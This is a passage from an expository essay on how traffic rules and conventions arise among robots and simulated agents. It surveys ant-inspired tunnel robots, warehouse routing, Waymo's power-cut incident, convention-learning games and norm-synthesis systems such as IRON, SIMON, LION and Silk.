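*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reports. With 200 reports in groups of five and a correlation of only 0.25, this gives 100. Thirty jams in 100 crossings have an interval of roughly 21 to 40%, which again includes the threshold.

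Robots should count jams rather than reports, by merging reports from the same place and time. To do this, they need synchronized clocks, a shared map, and somewhere to send their reports. The records should cover several days, in case all the jams happened on one unusual afternoon. Robots should also avoid recalculating after every crossing and adopting a rule the first time the interval clears the threshold, because each new calculation is another chance to mistake a run of bad luck for a lasting problem.

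### Ants and robots in a tunnel

A group can sometimes clear its jams without its members sharing information about them. Aguilar and colleagues watched groups of about 30 fire ants dig for 48 hours in wet glass particles. The tunnels were about as wide as an ant is long, so crowding could easily have stopped the work. Between 22 and 31% of the ants, depending on the moisture, never went in to dig. The others shared the work very unequally, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 0 means that all work equally and 1 means that a single ant does everything. Ants also turned back without a load on roughly a fifth to a quarter of their trips in the first three hours, often because others were crowding the end of the tunnel.

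The researchers used simulations to find out why idleness and retreat might help. In a tunnel with one lane, only the first ant in can reach the end. Any ant that follows meets the first one coming back and must retreat, getting in the way as it backs out. Traffic therefore flows best with one ant in the tunnel at a time. The researchers then made each simulated ant enter less often the more often it had turned back without digging. Although each ant needed to remember only its own wasted trips, the group quickly divided the work much as the real ants did.

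They then tried both habits on groups of up to four robots, which dug up clumps of hollow plastic balls with loose magnets inside. The tunnel was three robots wide, but the robots were oblong and had trouble turning. When every robot went straight back to dig after each load, four robots regularly clogged the tunnel. Two would get stuck, a third would join them before they could get free, and soon none of them could move. Giving the robots unequal chances of entering, copied from the ants, made clusters rarer. Having them give up after a time limit made clusters shorter. With four robots, groups using either program dug more than groups that always went straight back. With three or fewer, clusters broke up quickly under all the programs, so there was little to fix.

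In a Georgia Tech press release, *More workers working might not get more work done* (2018), Daniel Goldman, one of the researchers, said that ants in crowded nests have to develop "sophisticated social rules". The simulated ants managed with much less, since none of them knew what the others were doing or expected anything of them. Real ants may not know much more. According to Physics Today's *Ants know the secret to avoiding traffic jams*, the researchers tracked each ant's visits to find out how it learned to avoid clogs without information about what the others were doing.

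In the robot experiment, people noticed the clogs and programmed the remedies. A robot could detect that it wasn't making progress, but the researchers had set the time limit and chosen what it would do when time ran out. This was a rule for individual behaviour, not just a change of route, but no robot had judged that the group needed it. The experiment suggests that robots that do have to make that judgement should try simple individual habits first. The *j* in the inequality should then include only the jams that remain.

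### Congestion in warehouses

In large warehouses, software can compare the advantages and drawbacks of traffic arrangements before any robot moves. One method uses a guidance graph, a map of the floor that assigns a weight to every move between neighbouring squares. A planner looks for the route with the lowest total weight for each robot. If driving north in a certain aisle is given a high weight, most northbound robots will use another aisle, but a robot will still go that way if the detour would have a higher total weight.

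In *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs*, Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also let their software close an aisle to traffic in one direction. This prevents head-on meetings there but makes some trips longer. The software generated arrangements, simulated them with between 200 and 1,500 robots, and kept those in which robots reached the most destinations per time step. One-way aisles were most useful with a simple planner that moves robots step by step. They usually added little with a planner that searches ahead for collision-free paths, since that planner already sends fewer robots down aisles with high weights. On a completely open floor with the simple planner, adjusting weights alone beat every arrangement with one-way traffic.

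The higher penalty changes only the routes. The one-way aisle is closer to a rule, but like a locked gate, it isn't a norm, because the planner never includes the forbidden move in a robot's options. In both cases, the researchers chose the number of destinations reached as the goal, and an optimiser found the arrangement without the robots noticing a problem or changing anything.

This method would not help in the narrow corridor between two rooms. Robots must be able to get from any place to any other, so Zhang and colleagues keep a link open in both directions if it is the only connection between two parts of the map. The corridor is such a link, and making it permanently one-way would strand every robot in the same room. It needs an arrangement that changes over time, such as taking turns, which a map of fixed penalties and directions can't represent.

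Some methods act before a jam forms. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) adds up the shortest paths that robots would take if each were alone, estimates from this where they would crowd together, and improves the warehouse layout accordingly. It also describes earlier work by Han and Yu, whose planner penalizes places already on other robots' planned paths, so that later paths spread out. Han and Yu's method changes routes, whereas a new layout is a lasting physical arrangement that could be part of an institution, although again one that people and their software create for the robots.

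The most prominent commercial system is DeepFleet, which Amazon announced on 1 July 2025 (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*). Amazon compared it to an intelligent traffic management system and claimed that it would improve its robots' travel time by 10%, but didn't explain how it got that figure. The technical paper describes four models that learned from up to five million robot-hours of warehouse traffic to predict where robots will go next, but it presents congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as applications that Amazon still had to develop.

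The predictions were fairly good. The researchers tested the models on seven warehouse floors over seven days, predicting 60 seconds ahead. The best model's estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4% of the real share. Such forecasts could help a central system send robots around a jam before it forms. But the models learned how robots move under Amazon's existing traffic arrangements, so an accurate forecast doesn't show what would happen under a different rule. Amazon's engineers chose the measure of congestion and decide what to do with the forecasts. So far, the company has described better routes but has published nothing that shows the robots adopting a new rule.

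### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

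Waymo's staff worked out the cause, and its engineers updated the whole fleet's software to give cars information about power cuts and let them proceed more decisively. The update changed a rule about when to ask for help, not just the cars' routes, but the cars had no part in making the change. A car using only its own records would probably have identified the dark traffic light as the cause, because that was why it had stopped. To find the actual cause, it would have needed data showing that many other cars were waiting for the same few people. Even then, another rule about who goes first would have been the wrong remedy, because the cars already had one and were waiting for permission to use it.

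## Can robots come to share a rule that nobody wrote?

Waymo's engineers changed the rule for their cars, but a group of robots can also acquire a rule that nobody has stated. If each robot repeats what worked and drops what didn't, they may all end up doing the same thing. This is called norm emergence, the spread of a shared behaviour through learning or imitation. No robot has to collect reports or recognise that a problem keeps recurring, because each jam makes the robots in it less likely to repeat what they were doing.

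### Keeping left or keeping right

Suppose the corridor is now wide enough for two robots to pass if both keep to their own left or both to their own right. If they choose differently, they block each other. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the table below, the first number in each cell is robot 1's payoff and the second is robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
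|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Robot 1 keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If every robot keeps right, one that switches to the left loses a point at every meeting instead of gaining one. The same is true the other way round. Both arrangements are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no robot can do better by changing alone, and the payoffs are the same for both.

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies a simple way for agents to settle on a side. Each agent adds up what each option has earned it so far and switches only if the other option has the higher total. An untried option has a total of 0.

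For example, five robots might use this method to reach a convention about which side to keep to. Robots A, B and C start by keeping right, while D and E keep left.

| Meeting | Payoff to each | What changes | Robots keeping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | Nothing | 3 |
| C and D | −1 | C switches to left, D to right | 3 |
| A and E | −1 | E switches to right | 4 |
| B and C | −1 | Nothing | 4 |
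| C and D | −1 | C switches to right | 5 |

In the second meeting, C and D swap sides, so the number of robots keeping to each side doesn't change. In the third, A and E both lose a point, but A gained one earlier from meeting B. A's total for keeping right is now 0, no worse than its total for keeping left, so it stays. E has no earlier gain to offset its loss, so it switches.

Robots in the majority are more likely to have such a gain. At the start, a robot that keeps right has a 2 in 4 chance that the next robot it meets also keeps right, while a robot that keeps left has only a 1 in 4 chance of meeting another that keeps left. The majority can still lose, since a few chance meetings between D and E early on might have led the group to keep left instead.

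Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in this game, comparing totals amounts to adopting whichever option an agent has seen others use more often. Each robot therefore has a rough record of what to expect from the others. This falls well short of the mutual expectations Hume had in mind, because no robot knows that the others expect anything of it.

### How quickly a convention spreads

Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted a method for choices that a designer could not have foreseen. They imagined factory robots that receive a new set of parts after five years of work. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two attachments, both introduced after the designer had finished. Either attachment works, but robots that choose different ones will have to make expensive conversions when they join their parts together. The designer could not have told the robots which attachment to use, but could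 have told them how to learn from results. The method therefore never refers to an option by name, or to a particular robot that the others should copy.

The researchers proved that agents using this method will almost certainly reach a convention if they meet often enough, and will then keep it. They also proved that for any method of this kind, if *n* agents meet in random pairs, the number of meetings they need grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. An agent that starts with the losing option can't change until it meets another agent, and random pairing takes a long time to reach the last few agents.

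Most of the simulations had 100 agents and 4,000 trials for each setting. After 800 meetings, or an average of 16 per agent, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 of the trials. Agents took longer to agree if they reconsidered their choice less often or frequently lost their memories. More options also slowed them down, but not by much. The number of successful trials halved only when the number of options more than quadrupled.

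A long memory was a disadvantage. When agents cleared their memories each time they switched, 3,298 trials succeeded instead of 3,010. Agents did best when their memory covered roughly the last 200 to 300 meetings in the whole group, counting meetings they took no part in and learned nothing from. Older experience misled them because many of the agents they had met had since switched. When *n* agents had a memory of 3*n* meetings, they all agreed in fewer than 3*n* log *n* meetings. For 100 agents, that is about 1,400 meetings if the logarithm is natural, or 28 per agent.

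A robot therefore needs different records for different purposes. It should look back over many days to judge whether jams are frequent enough to justify a rule, but rely on recent meetings to find out which side the others currently keep to.

Whether robots come to share a rule also depends on whom they meet. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, distinguish learning from many partners, which they call social learning, from learning by playing repeatedly against the same one. Suppose 20 robots always meet in the same ten pairs. Each pair will probably settle on a side, but if left and right are equally likely, the chance that all ten choose the same side is only 1 in 512. When partners keep changing, a choice that works with one robot soon fails with another. Sen and Airiau asked whether a whole population would settle on one norm under these conditions, and examined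 the effects of population size, separate social groups, and agents that learn in different ways.

Most robots' contacts fall between fixed pairs and random meetings. Robots that work in the same room meet often but rarely see those from the other end of the building. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, extended the social-learning model to agents with limits on whom they meet. Zschache (2017) simulated another simple form of learning from rewards and found that it could also establish conventions, but that the network of contacts affected how well agents coordinated. Robots in two separate rooms could settle on different sides early on, and the conflict would appear only when they met in the corridor.

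### Who stops at the crossing?

Keeping right is no harder for a robot than keeping left, but priority at a crossing is harder to settle because one robot has to wait. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues simulated a crossing that vehicles constantly enter and leave. When two vehicles are about to enter the same square, each chooses whether to go or stop. A vehicle that goes while the other stops gets 5 points. If both go, they collide and lose 6 points each. A vehicle that stops loses 1 point after one time step, and more the longer it waits, up to 6.

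Each vehicle keeps an estimate of what going and stopping are worth in that situation. After every encounter, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest payoff.

Suppose both estimates start at 0. A collision lowers the estimate for going to −1.2, and waiting one time step lowers the estimate for stopping to −0.2, so stopping now has the higher estimate. If the vehicle later tries going and the other vehicle stops, its estimate for going rises to 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.04, which is higher than the estimate for stopping. So if vehicles from one direction happen to stop more often, the cross traffic learns to go, which gives those vehicles more reason to stop.

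Vehicles also experiment by choosing at random, but they do so less often as they gain experience. The chance of a random choice is about 50% after a vehicle has met the same situation 14 times and 5% after 60 times. Each vehicle passes its estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so the rule can outlast the vehicles that learned it, as an institution should.

With equal traffic on both roads, north–south vehicles gained priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west vehicles in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, its vehicles always gained priority. This kept the average delay lower than the opposite rule would have, although each vehicle considered only its own payoffs. The vehicles' estimates took about 25,000 time steps to settle. When the researchers later switched the heavier traffic to the east–west road, the priority rule reversed in about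 6,000 steps. The rising penalty for waiting probably helped, since a vehicle that has waited six steps loses as much by stopping again as it would in a collision.

No vehicle punished another for breaking the rule. Collisions and delays were the only deterrents while the rule was forming, and Mashayekhi and colleagues left sanctions for future work. They did add a penalty they call guilt, which applied only after the rule had settled. A vehicle with priority lost points for using it if the other vehicle had suffered much more from waiting. Vehicles learned to give way in such cases, and the number that waited the maximum of six steps fell from 650 to 425. Guilt is almost the opposite of an ordinary sanction, because it penalised vehicles for insisting on the priority the rule gave them.

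The full system had an average delay of about one time step, compared with 5.5 for a simulated traffic light that responded to arriving vehicles. But collisions took around 20,000 steps to fall sharply, which would be unacceptable with real vehicles. Robots could learn this way in simulation first, or in places where a mistake causes a jam rather than a crash.

The designers had also made many of the choices in advance, limiting the vehicles to going or stopping, setting the payoffs, and deciding what counted as a conflict. The researchers acknowledge that a shared definition of conflict helps the vehicles coordinate, but point out that it doesn't determine the outcome. This is fair, since the same definition led to opposite rules in almost equal numbers of runs. The vehicles settled who had priority, but they could not have come up with taking turns in batches or appointing a traffic regulator.

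### Road rules from self-play

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, left simulated cars more to work out. The cars learned by driving among copies of themselves, a method called self-play. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. It sensed its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and the researchers made this less reliable by deleting some of its readings. They report seven behaviours that resemble human road rules:

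| Behaviour | What the cars did | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying signals | Stopped for one signal value and went on another | Signals that changed between three values, and a fixed path |
| Keeping in lanes | Crossed a junction in two lanes on the right-hand side | A choice of path at the start of the trip |
| Right of way | Left a junction in order of arrival about 85% of the time | A fixed path through a junction copied from a real one |
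| Signalling | Sent messages related to their direction | A one-bit message to the car behind |
| Fast lanes | Faster cars kept right, slower cars left | Cars with different speed limits, and a choice of path at the start |
| Safe distance | Kept far enough apart about 98% of the time | A penalty for collisions |
| Slowing for pedestrians | Mostly stayed more than 6 metres away | Pedestrians on a crossing, and a penalty for hitting them |

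Only some of these behaviours are conventions. The side for faster cars is one, because the left would have worked equally well. The meaning of the signals is another. The cars received only the numbers 0, 0.5 and 1, with no colours, and the researchers had to watch the trained cars to find out which number they treated as red. Slowing down for pedestrians is not a convention, because it makes sense whatever other drivers do.

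The cars followed these rules more closely when it was harder to drive without them. A car alone at a junction had no reason to obey the signals. Cars with clear vision could sometimes cross safely on red, but they obeyed more often when their sensors were less reliable or the traffic was heavier. When there were few cars, they drove around the junction as if it were a roundabout, and when there were more, they formed lanes. They kept to their lanes more consistently when 25 or 50% of the lidar readings were deleted, but learned poorly when 75% were deleted. A rule can therefore arise in response to a need that no car recognises, but the cars must see well enough to learn the rule.

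This experiment shows less about how a rule spreads, because Pal and colleagues used one neural network to control all the cars, and it learned from all their experience. If the network learned to keep right, every car kept right without learning the rule from another car. A shared network could suit a company whose vehicles all run the same software. Robots from two manufacturers would be more like the agents of Shoham and Tennenholtz, each changing its behavior based on its own history.

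### Settling on a poor rule

In the examples so far, the options have mostly been equally good, or the better one has won. Caldas and Coelho (1999), in *The Origin of Institutions*, tested what happens when some options are better than others, in the colour experiments described earlier. They used 100 simulated players and 16 colours. After every round, each player copied a choice picked at random from everyone's, with higher-payoff choices more likely to be picked. Players sometimes altered the copy at random or combined it with another.

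When only the number of matching players mattered, the players always converged on a colour that had been popular from the start. When some colours were also worth more than others, they settled on the best one in five of ten runs and on a worse one in the other five.

Silva and Lima described convergence on the best colour as unlikely, which is too pessimistic for these results. Picking one of 16 colours at random would succeed in about one run in 16, and the players did clearly better than that. But ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 19 to 81%, and even a rate at the upper end would leave a considerable risk of a lasting mistake.

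The size of the mistake affects how hard it is to correct. Suppose, as in Silva and Lima's account, that colour 16 is worth 16 times as much as colour 1, and that the values in between rise evenly. All 100 players are using colour *k*, and *m* of them move to colour 16. Those who moved now earn more than those who stayed if

16*m* > *k*(100 − *m*).

If the group is stuck on colour 1, six players are enough to start a change. After they move, they earn 96 each and the others earn 94, so the rest will tend to imitate them. It takes 34 players if the group is stuck on colour 8 and 49 if it is stuck on colour 15. The better the current convention is, the more players must move to escape it, and a convention almost as good as the best takes nearly half the group. A mediocre traffic rule for robots in a corridor may therefore last longer than a very bad one.

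### When cheating pays

The third experiment by Caldas and Coelho gave players a reason to cheat, unlike colour matching, where all the players wanted to match. It used the envelope game described earlier, which pays players according to what they announce rather than what they put in. Each simulated player had a rule for how much to announce, up to 50, and a "moral disposition" between 0 and 1 that determined how honestly it contributed.

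Honesty didn't last because cheating was more profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that ten players each contribute 50 and the organiser doubles the total. Each receives 100, a profit of 50. If one player announces 50 but contributes nothing, the doubled total falls to 900 and everyone receives 90. The cheat then makes a profit of 90 and each honest player makes 40. Players who copy the most successful player will copy the cheat, and once all ten cheat, there is nothing to share.

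In the simulation, contributions at first rose along with the announcements. But once the announcements reached the maximum, contributions collapsed, and the group's payoff reached zero by around generation 120. The players learned by imitating success, as in the colour experiments. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn more generally that good behaviour by the parts of a system doesn't always have good effects on the whole.

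Robots could run into the same problem at the simulated crossing. A vehicle with priority gives way if the other has lost much more from waiting, so a vehicle that exaggerated its delays would get through sooner. Mashayekhi and colleagues assumed that vehicles know one another's losses and share their experience truthfully. If the vehicles also learned what to report, they would have the same reason to lie as the players with the envelopes.

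Shoham and Tennenholtz found a partial exception in another game, in which two agents gain 1 each if they cooperate and lose 2 each if they both defect. If only one defects, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. They proved that agents who compare total rewards will eventually all cooperate, although each could gain by defecting. But in simulations this took so long that they considered the method useless for most practical purposes. Agents that kept experimenting and compared average payoffs would also discover that defecting against a cooperator gains them three times as much as cooperating.

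Caldas and Coelho prevented the collapse by adding an inspector that opened every envelope and penalised players whose contributions didn't match their announcements. Contributions reached the maximum by generation 20 and stayed close to it. The players learned to be honest, but the researchers had created the inspector and given it the power to punish. Whether robots can make a rule binding on one another is a separate problem.

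### Can robots escape a bad convention?

The simplest way for robots to escape a rule they are stuck on is to experiment more, but this would constantly disrupt the group. Suppose 100 robots are stuck on colour 1, and each has a 5% chance in every round of trying a colour at random. The chance that at least six try colour 16 in the same round is only about one in a million. More frequent experiments would raise that chance, but a robot that tries keeping left where everyone else keeps right will block the corridor, and the group can't rely on a rule that its members often break.

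Experiments become much more useful if robots can tell one another the results. One robot tries colour 16 alone and earns 16 points, while the others earn only 1 point for each player on colour 1. If it can report this and get five others to join it in the next round, the six will earn more than the rest of the group. Caldas and Coelho suggested that players who could discuss a joint strategy would be more likely to reach the best colour, but they did not test this. Agents built on language models can at least hold such a discussion. A leader could also announce a colour and a time to switch. Shoham and Tennenholtz ruled out leaders to study groups of indistinguishable agents, though they acknowledged that it is often useful to treat some agents differently, such as a "Head Robot".

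Talking works well for agreeing on colours because every robot gains from the better convention, so none has much reason to lie about it. Talking is less reliable for settling priority at a crossing, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The group may then need a decision procedure, which can also produce a bad rule.

Caldas and Coelho tested this with a vote. They changed the envelope game so that every player had to contribute a minimum amount, with a 90% chance of inspection. Every 20 generations, the players voted on whether to share the proceeds in proportion to contributions or by a rule that favored players with more power, which here meant more weight in the vote. When all the players started with equal power, they unanimously chose to reward contributions, and the group did well. When power was unequal, the other rule won a majority of the weighted votes without the support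 of a majority of players. Contributions were then lower and less stable.

The researchers had written both rules, so the players chose an institution rather than creating one. The powerful players did better under the rule that made the group poorer, and they had enough votes to keep it. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, because the players had tried each rule for 50 generations before the first vote.

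## Can software write a new rule from observed conflicts?

The players in the envelope game could vote only for rules that the researchers had written. A program can write rules itself if it has a language for expressing them and a way to tell whether they work. This is called norm synthesis, and it can happen before a system starts (off-line) or while it is running (run-time). Off-line synthesis requires a model of everything the agents might do, which is hard to provide when robots come and go. Run-time synthesis can start with no rules and create them in response to problems as they occur.

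In 2013, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced a run-time method, IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*. They tried it on simulated cars at a junction with no traffic rules.

Two roads, each with one lane in each direction, cross on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Three cars enter at every tick, the simulation's unit of time, and each moves one cell per tick towards a random exit. The researchers kept the traffic dense to produce many collisions. A car can see the three cells to its left, front and right, and can either go or stop.

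Every norm that IRON writes pairs a condition, which describes what a car sees in the three cells, with an action the car must, may or must not take. Each cell can be empty or hold a car heading in one of four directions, so there are 5³ = 125 possible situations. A condition can also leave a cell unspecified, which adds a sixth option for each cell and gives 6³ = 216 possible conditions.

### From a collision to a "give way" rule

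Suppose car A is driving north and car B is driving east, and both are about to enter the same cell. A sees B on its left, heading right, and B sees A on its right, heading left. The other cells each car can see are empty. Both cars move forward and collide at the next tick.

IRON uses a test supplied by the designer to detect the collision, and compares the junction just before and just after it. In *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explain that IRON then looks up what a car involved in the collision could see one tick earlier and what that car did. If that car is A, IRON writes a norm that prohibits A's action in A's situation: "If there is a car on your left heading right, and nothing in front or on your right, do not go." Since a car can only go or stop, the norm requires it to stop.

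IRON sends the norm to every car. The norm describes the junction from the driver's point of view, so it also applies to cars driving south or west. The next time two cars meet this way, the one in A's position stops and the other drives through.

If IRON had looked up B instead, cars would now give way to the right. Either rule prevents this collision, so the choice between them is a matter of convention, but here a program makes that choice for all the cars at once.

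IRON creates a new rule after a single collision, without waiting for the problem to recur. The rule is provisional, since making it permanent on that evidence would be rash. IRON tests it on the traffic that follows, using two scores.

The first score is effectiveness, which measures how well the norm works when cars obey it. If *s* cars obey it safely in a given period and *c* cars obey it but collide anyway, the result for that period is

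*s* / (*s* + 5*c*).

The other score, necessity, measures how much harm follows when cars disobey. If *h* violations end in a collision and *u* don't, the result is

2*h* / (2*h* + *u*).

Suppose six cars obey the norm and one still collides. The effectiveness result is 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5, because one collision counts as much as five safe stops. If three cars disobey and one collides, the necessity result is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. IRON updates a running average with each new result, much as the vehicles at the simulated crossing did with their payoffs.

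To measure whether a norm is necessary, IRON needs some cars to disobey it, because if every car always complied, IRON could not tell a vital rule from a pointless one. In the main experiment, each car ignored the norms 30% of the time, at random. The corridor robots, which always halted on "stop", would have given IRON no such evidence. Because the cars disobeyed at random, they weren't breaking norms to gain anything. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) addressed this in a later method that lets norms evolve and aims for sets of norms that it is rational to follow.

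If either score stays below 0.2 for long enough, IRON withdraws the norm. If both scores stay above 0.6 for a whole family of norms, it merges them. Suppose IRON has separate norms for a car on the left heading right, one for each thing that might be in the right-hand cell. If they all work well, IRON replaces them with one norm that ignores the right-hand cell. After doing the same for the cell in front, it has the general rule "give way to cars from the left". IRON stores the old norms and can bring back the ones that worked if the general rule starts to fail. Silva and Lima wanted robots to remember lapsed institutions for much the same reason.

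### How well the rules worked

With 30% disobedience, IRON settled on a stable set of norms in all 100 runs, and cars that followed them no longer collided. In a typical run, the first collision happened at tick 13. By tick 41, IRON had nine norms and merged some of them for the first time. It wrote its last new norm at tick 3,215 and made its last merger at tick 3,349, which left four norms:

| Stop if you see | Effectiveness | Necessity |
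|---|---|---|
| A car on your left, heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on your left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on your right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A car in front, heading the same way as you | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm requires cars to keep their distance. Breaking it occasionally causes a crash but is usually harmless because the car in front moves on, which explains the low necessity score of 0.33. IRON kept the norm because that score is above the threshold for withdrawal.

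The effectiveness scores are below 1 even though cars that followed the norms had stopped colliding. When several norms apply in a collision, IRON can't identify which one was responsible, so it lowers the scores of all of them. A good norm can therefore lose points because another driver broke a different norm.

Cars following IRON's norms took an average of 27 ticks for a trip that would take 19 on an empty road. Cars following traffic lights took 46. The gap would have been smaller with better traffic lights, because these gave green to only one of the four approaches at a time, so even cars coming from opposite directions had to take turns.

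IRON also settled on a stable set of norms in every run even when cars broke them up to half the time. Above that rate, it increasingly alternated between withdrawing and restoring norms, and above 80% it never reached a stable set.

### Simpler rules and fewer of them

IRON merges specific norms into a general one only if it has a norm for every case the general one would cover. Suppose it has created norms, based on collisions, that cars should give way to ambulances and police cars, but no car has ever crashed after failing to give way to a fire engine. IRON then has no norm about fire engines, so it can't merge the other two into "give way to emergency vehicles".

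Its successor, SIMON, takes the risk of merging the norms about ambulances and police cars into one about emergency vehicles, and undoes the merger if it turns out badly for fire engines. Morales and colleagues ran each method 200 times at the junction. IRON ended up with about nine norms on average, and the best version of SIMON with about five, which had 61% fewer conditions in total. SIMON took 14% longer to settle but was far more consistent. It produced the same set of norms in 141 of the 200 runs and only 30 different sets altogether. IRON produced 173 different sets, so anyone who has to approve the rules would need to do a fresh check for almost every run.

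SIMON's usual five norms included both "give way to the left" and "give way to the right". When two cars meet at a corner, each of these norms applies to one of them, so both have to stop. If both cars always obeyed, they would wait for each other indefinitely. In the simulation, one of them would soon disobey and drive on. Even if neither did, SIMON would not have flagged the deadlock, because the designer had set it to look for collisions and the stopped cars would not collide.

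A third method, LION, finds such pairs. In *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had it record how often two cars avoided a collision when both obeyed their norms and when only one did. LION compares the records after at least 20 cases of each kind. If the cars avoid collisions as often when only one obeys, the norms are substitutes and LION normally drops one. If both cars have to obey, it treats the norms as complementary and tries to keep them together. In 96% of the simulations, LION's sets of norms contained on average 90% fewer pairs of substitutes than SIMON's, so the cars were freer to drive.

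### Who does the writing?

In all three methods, the cars have no part in writing the rules. In *Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues use the term "central authority" for the program that watches the traffic and writes the norms. The cars influence the norms only indirectly, through their collisions and the norms they break.

*Silk*, a 2016 system by Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, gave the cars more choice. Its "generator" monitors the whole junction and looks one step ahead. If two cars are about to occupy the same cell, it issues a law that neither can break, which makes it more a constraint than a norm. If cars on crossing paths are about to enter the junction together, it recommends a norm, which each car may accept by stopping or reject by going.

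If every car accepted the recommendation, nobody would move, and if every car rejected it, they would all enter at once. The generator therefore identifies a situation that needs a rule but doesn't decide who has priority. The cars learn that from their payoffs and pass it on to newcomers, as in the later crossing experiment by some of the same researchers.

In one version, the payoffs favoured stopping for east–west cars and going for north–south cars, and north–south cars gained priority, as expected. When both groups had the same payoffs, north–south cars gained priority in 502 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in 498. The researchers then made 10% of the east–west cars go every time, regardless of the experience they had inherited, and east–west cars gained priority in all 1,000 runs. A small group that does not learn can thus decide the rule for everyone, and the owner of a few such robots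 could do this on purpose.

Researchers compared Silk with a traffic light that responded to arriving cars, a tougher comparison than IRON's. Trips averaged 25.7 ticks with Silk and 27.8 with the traffic light, a saving of 7%. The researchers also tried a version in which the generator briefly reversed the priority for cars that had waited too long, and compared it with a light that limited how long green could last. The saving rose to 16%, but more than half of the increase came from the traffic light getting slower.

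In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) proposed that agents governed by rules should be able to request new ones. The idea comes from Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, under which people affected by rules should help make them and rules should suit local conditions. An agent might request a new norm because following the current ones leads to conflict, because breaking them is repeatedly the sensible choice, or because it has thought of a better one.

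The request goes to a synthesiser, an agent that knows the system's goals and watches over some of the participants. The synthesiser writes a norm, or checks the participant's own suggestion, and defends it in a discussion with the other synthesisers. If enough of them agree, the norm goes to an "Oracle", which sees the whole system and makes the final decision, with a human's approval where mistakes could be dangerous. The participants then learn of the new norm and decide whether to adopt it.

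| | Who spots the problem | Who writes the rule | What the writer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRON, SIMON and LION | A monitor, after a collision | The monitor | Collisions, and what the cars saw and did just before |
| Silk | A generator, one step ahead | The generator recommends and the cars settle priority | The whole junction |
| Requests to synthesisers | A participant | A synthesiser, subject to a vote and final approval | Its own participants' actions and the state of their surroundings |

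Requests come closest to what Silva, Pereira and Lima wanted, because the participants themselves notice the need for a rule. A robot that keeps getting stuck in the corridor could report it, and a synthesiser could combine that report with others. The 2020 proposal included no experiment, but Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) later showed that the approach was feasible in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*. They wrote norms in InstAL, a language for specifying institutions, and revised them with XHAIL, a program that learns logical rules. Their case study showed that this could resolve conflicts as they arose, though a demonstration of feasibility is much weaker evidence than a thousand simulated runs. De Vos presented the work at a workshop as recently as November 2025, in *Evolving Normative Systems*.

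### Finding the right moment to prohibit

A norm has to govern something drivers control, so IRON prohibits actions rather than collisions. It prohibits only the action a car took one tick before the crash, which works at the junction because a car can stop within a tick.

IRON would not work in the narrow corridor. Suppose two robots meet halfway along. One tick earlier, each saw the other coming and drove on, so IRON would write the rule "do not drive on when a robot is coming towards you". The robots would then stop short of each other, and the corridor would still be blocked. Their mistake was to enter the corridor, perhaps twenty ticks earlier, when neither could see the other. The IRON researchers recognised this limitation and planned to search for causes further back in time.

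Dell'Anna and colleagues studied norms that can apply over a period of time. Each norm has a condition that switches it on, a situation that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline that switches it off. In the corridor, such a norm might forbid entering from this end once a robot has entered from the far end, until that robot has come out. The robots would have to tell one another when they enter and leave, but the rule would now apply when obeying it could help.

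### Why an exact rule is hard to find

These norms are harder to find because the software has to choose all three parts so that the norm separates the bad records from the good ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for finding norms could also be used to solve a famous logic puzzle quickly.

The puzzle, known as 3SAT, is a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method is fast in all cases.

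To turn the puzzle into a search for a norm, the researchers invent two situations for each variable. Situation *u*₁ stands for "*x*₁ is true" and *v*₁ for "*x*₁ is false". They add two more, *s* and *t*, and then make up records of behaviour:

| Record | Label | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, *t* | Bad | *s* switches the prohibition on and *t* breaks it |
| *s*, *v*₁, *u*₁, *t* | Good | At least one of *u*₁ and *v*₁ is a deadline |
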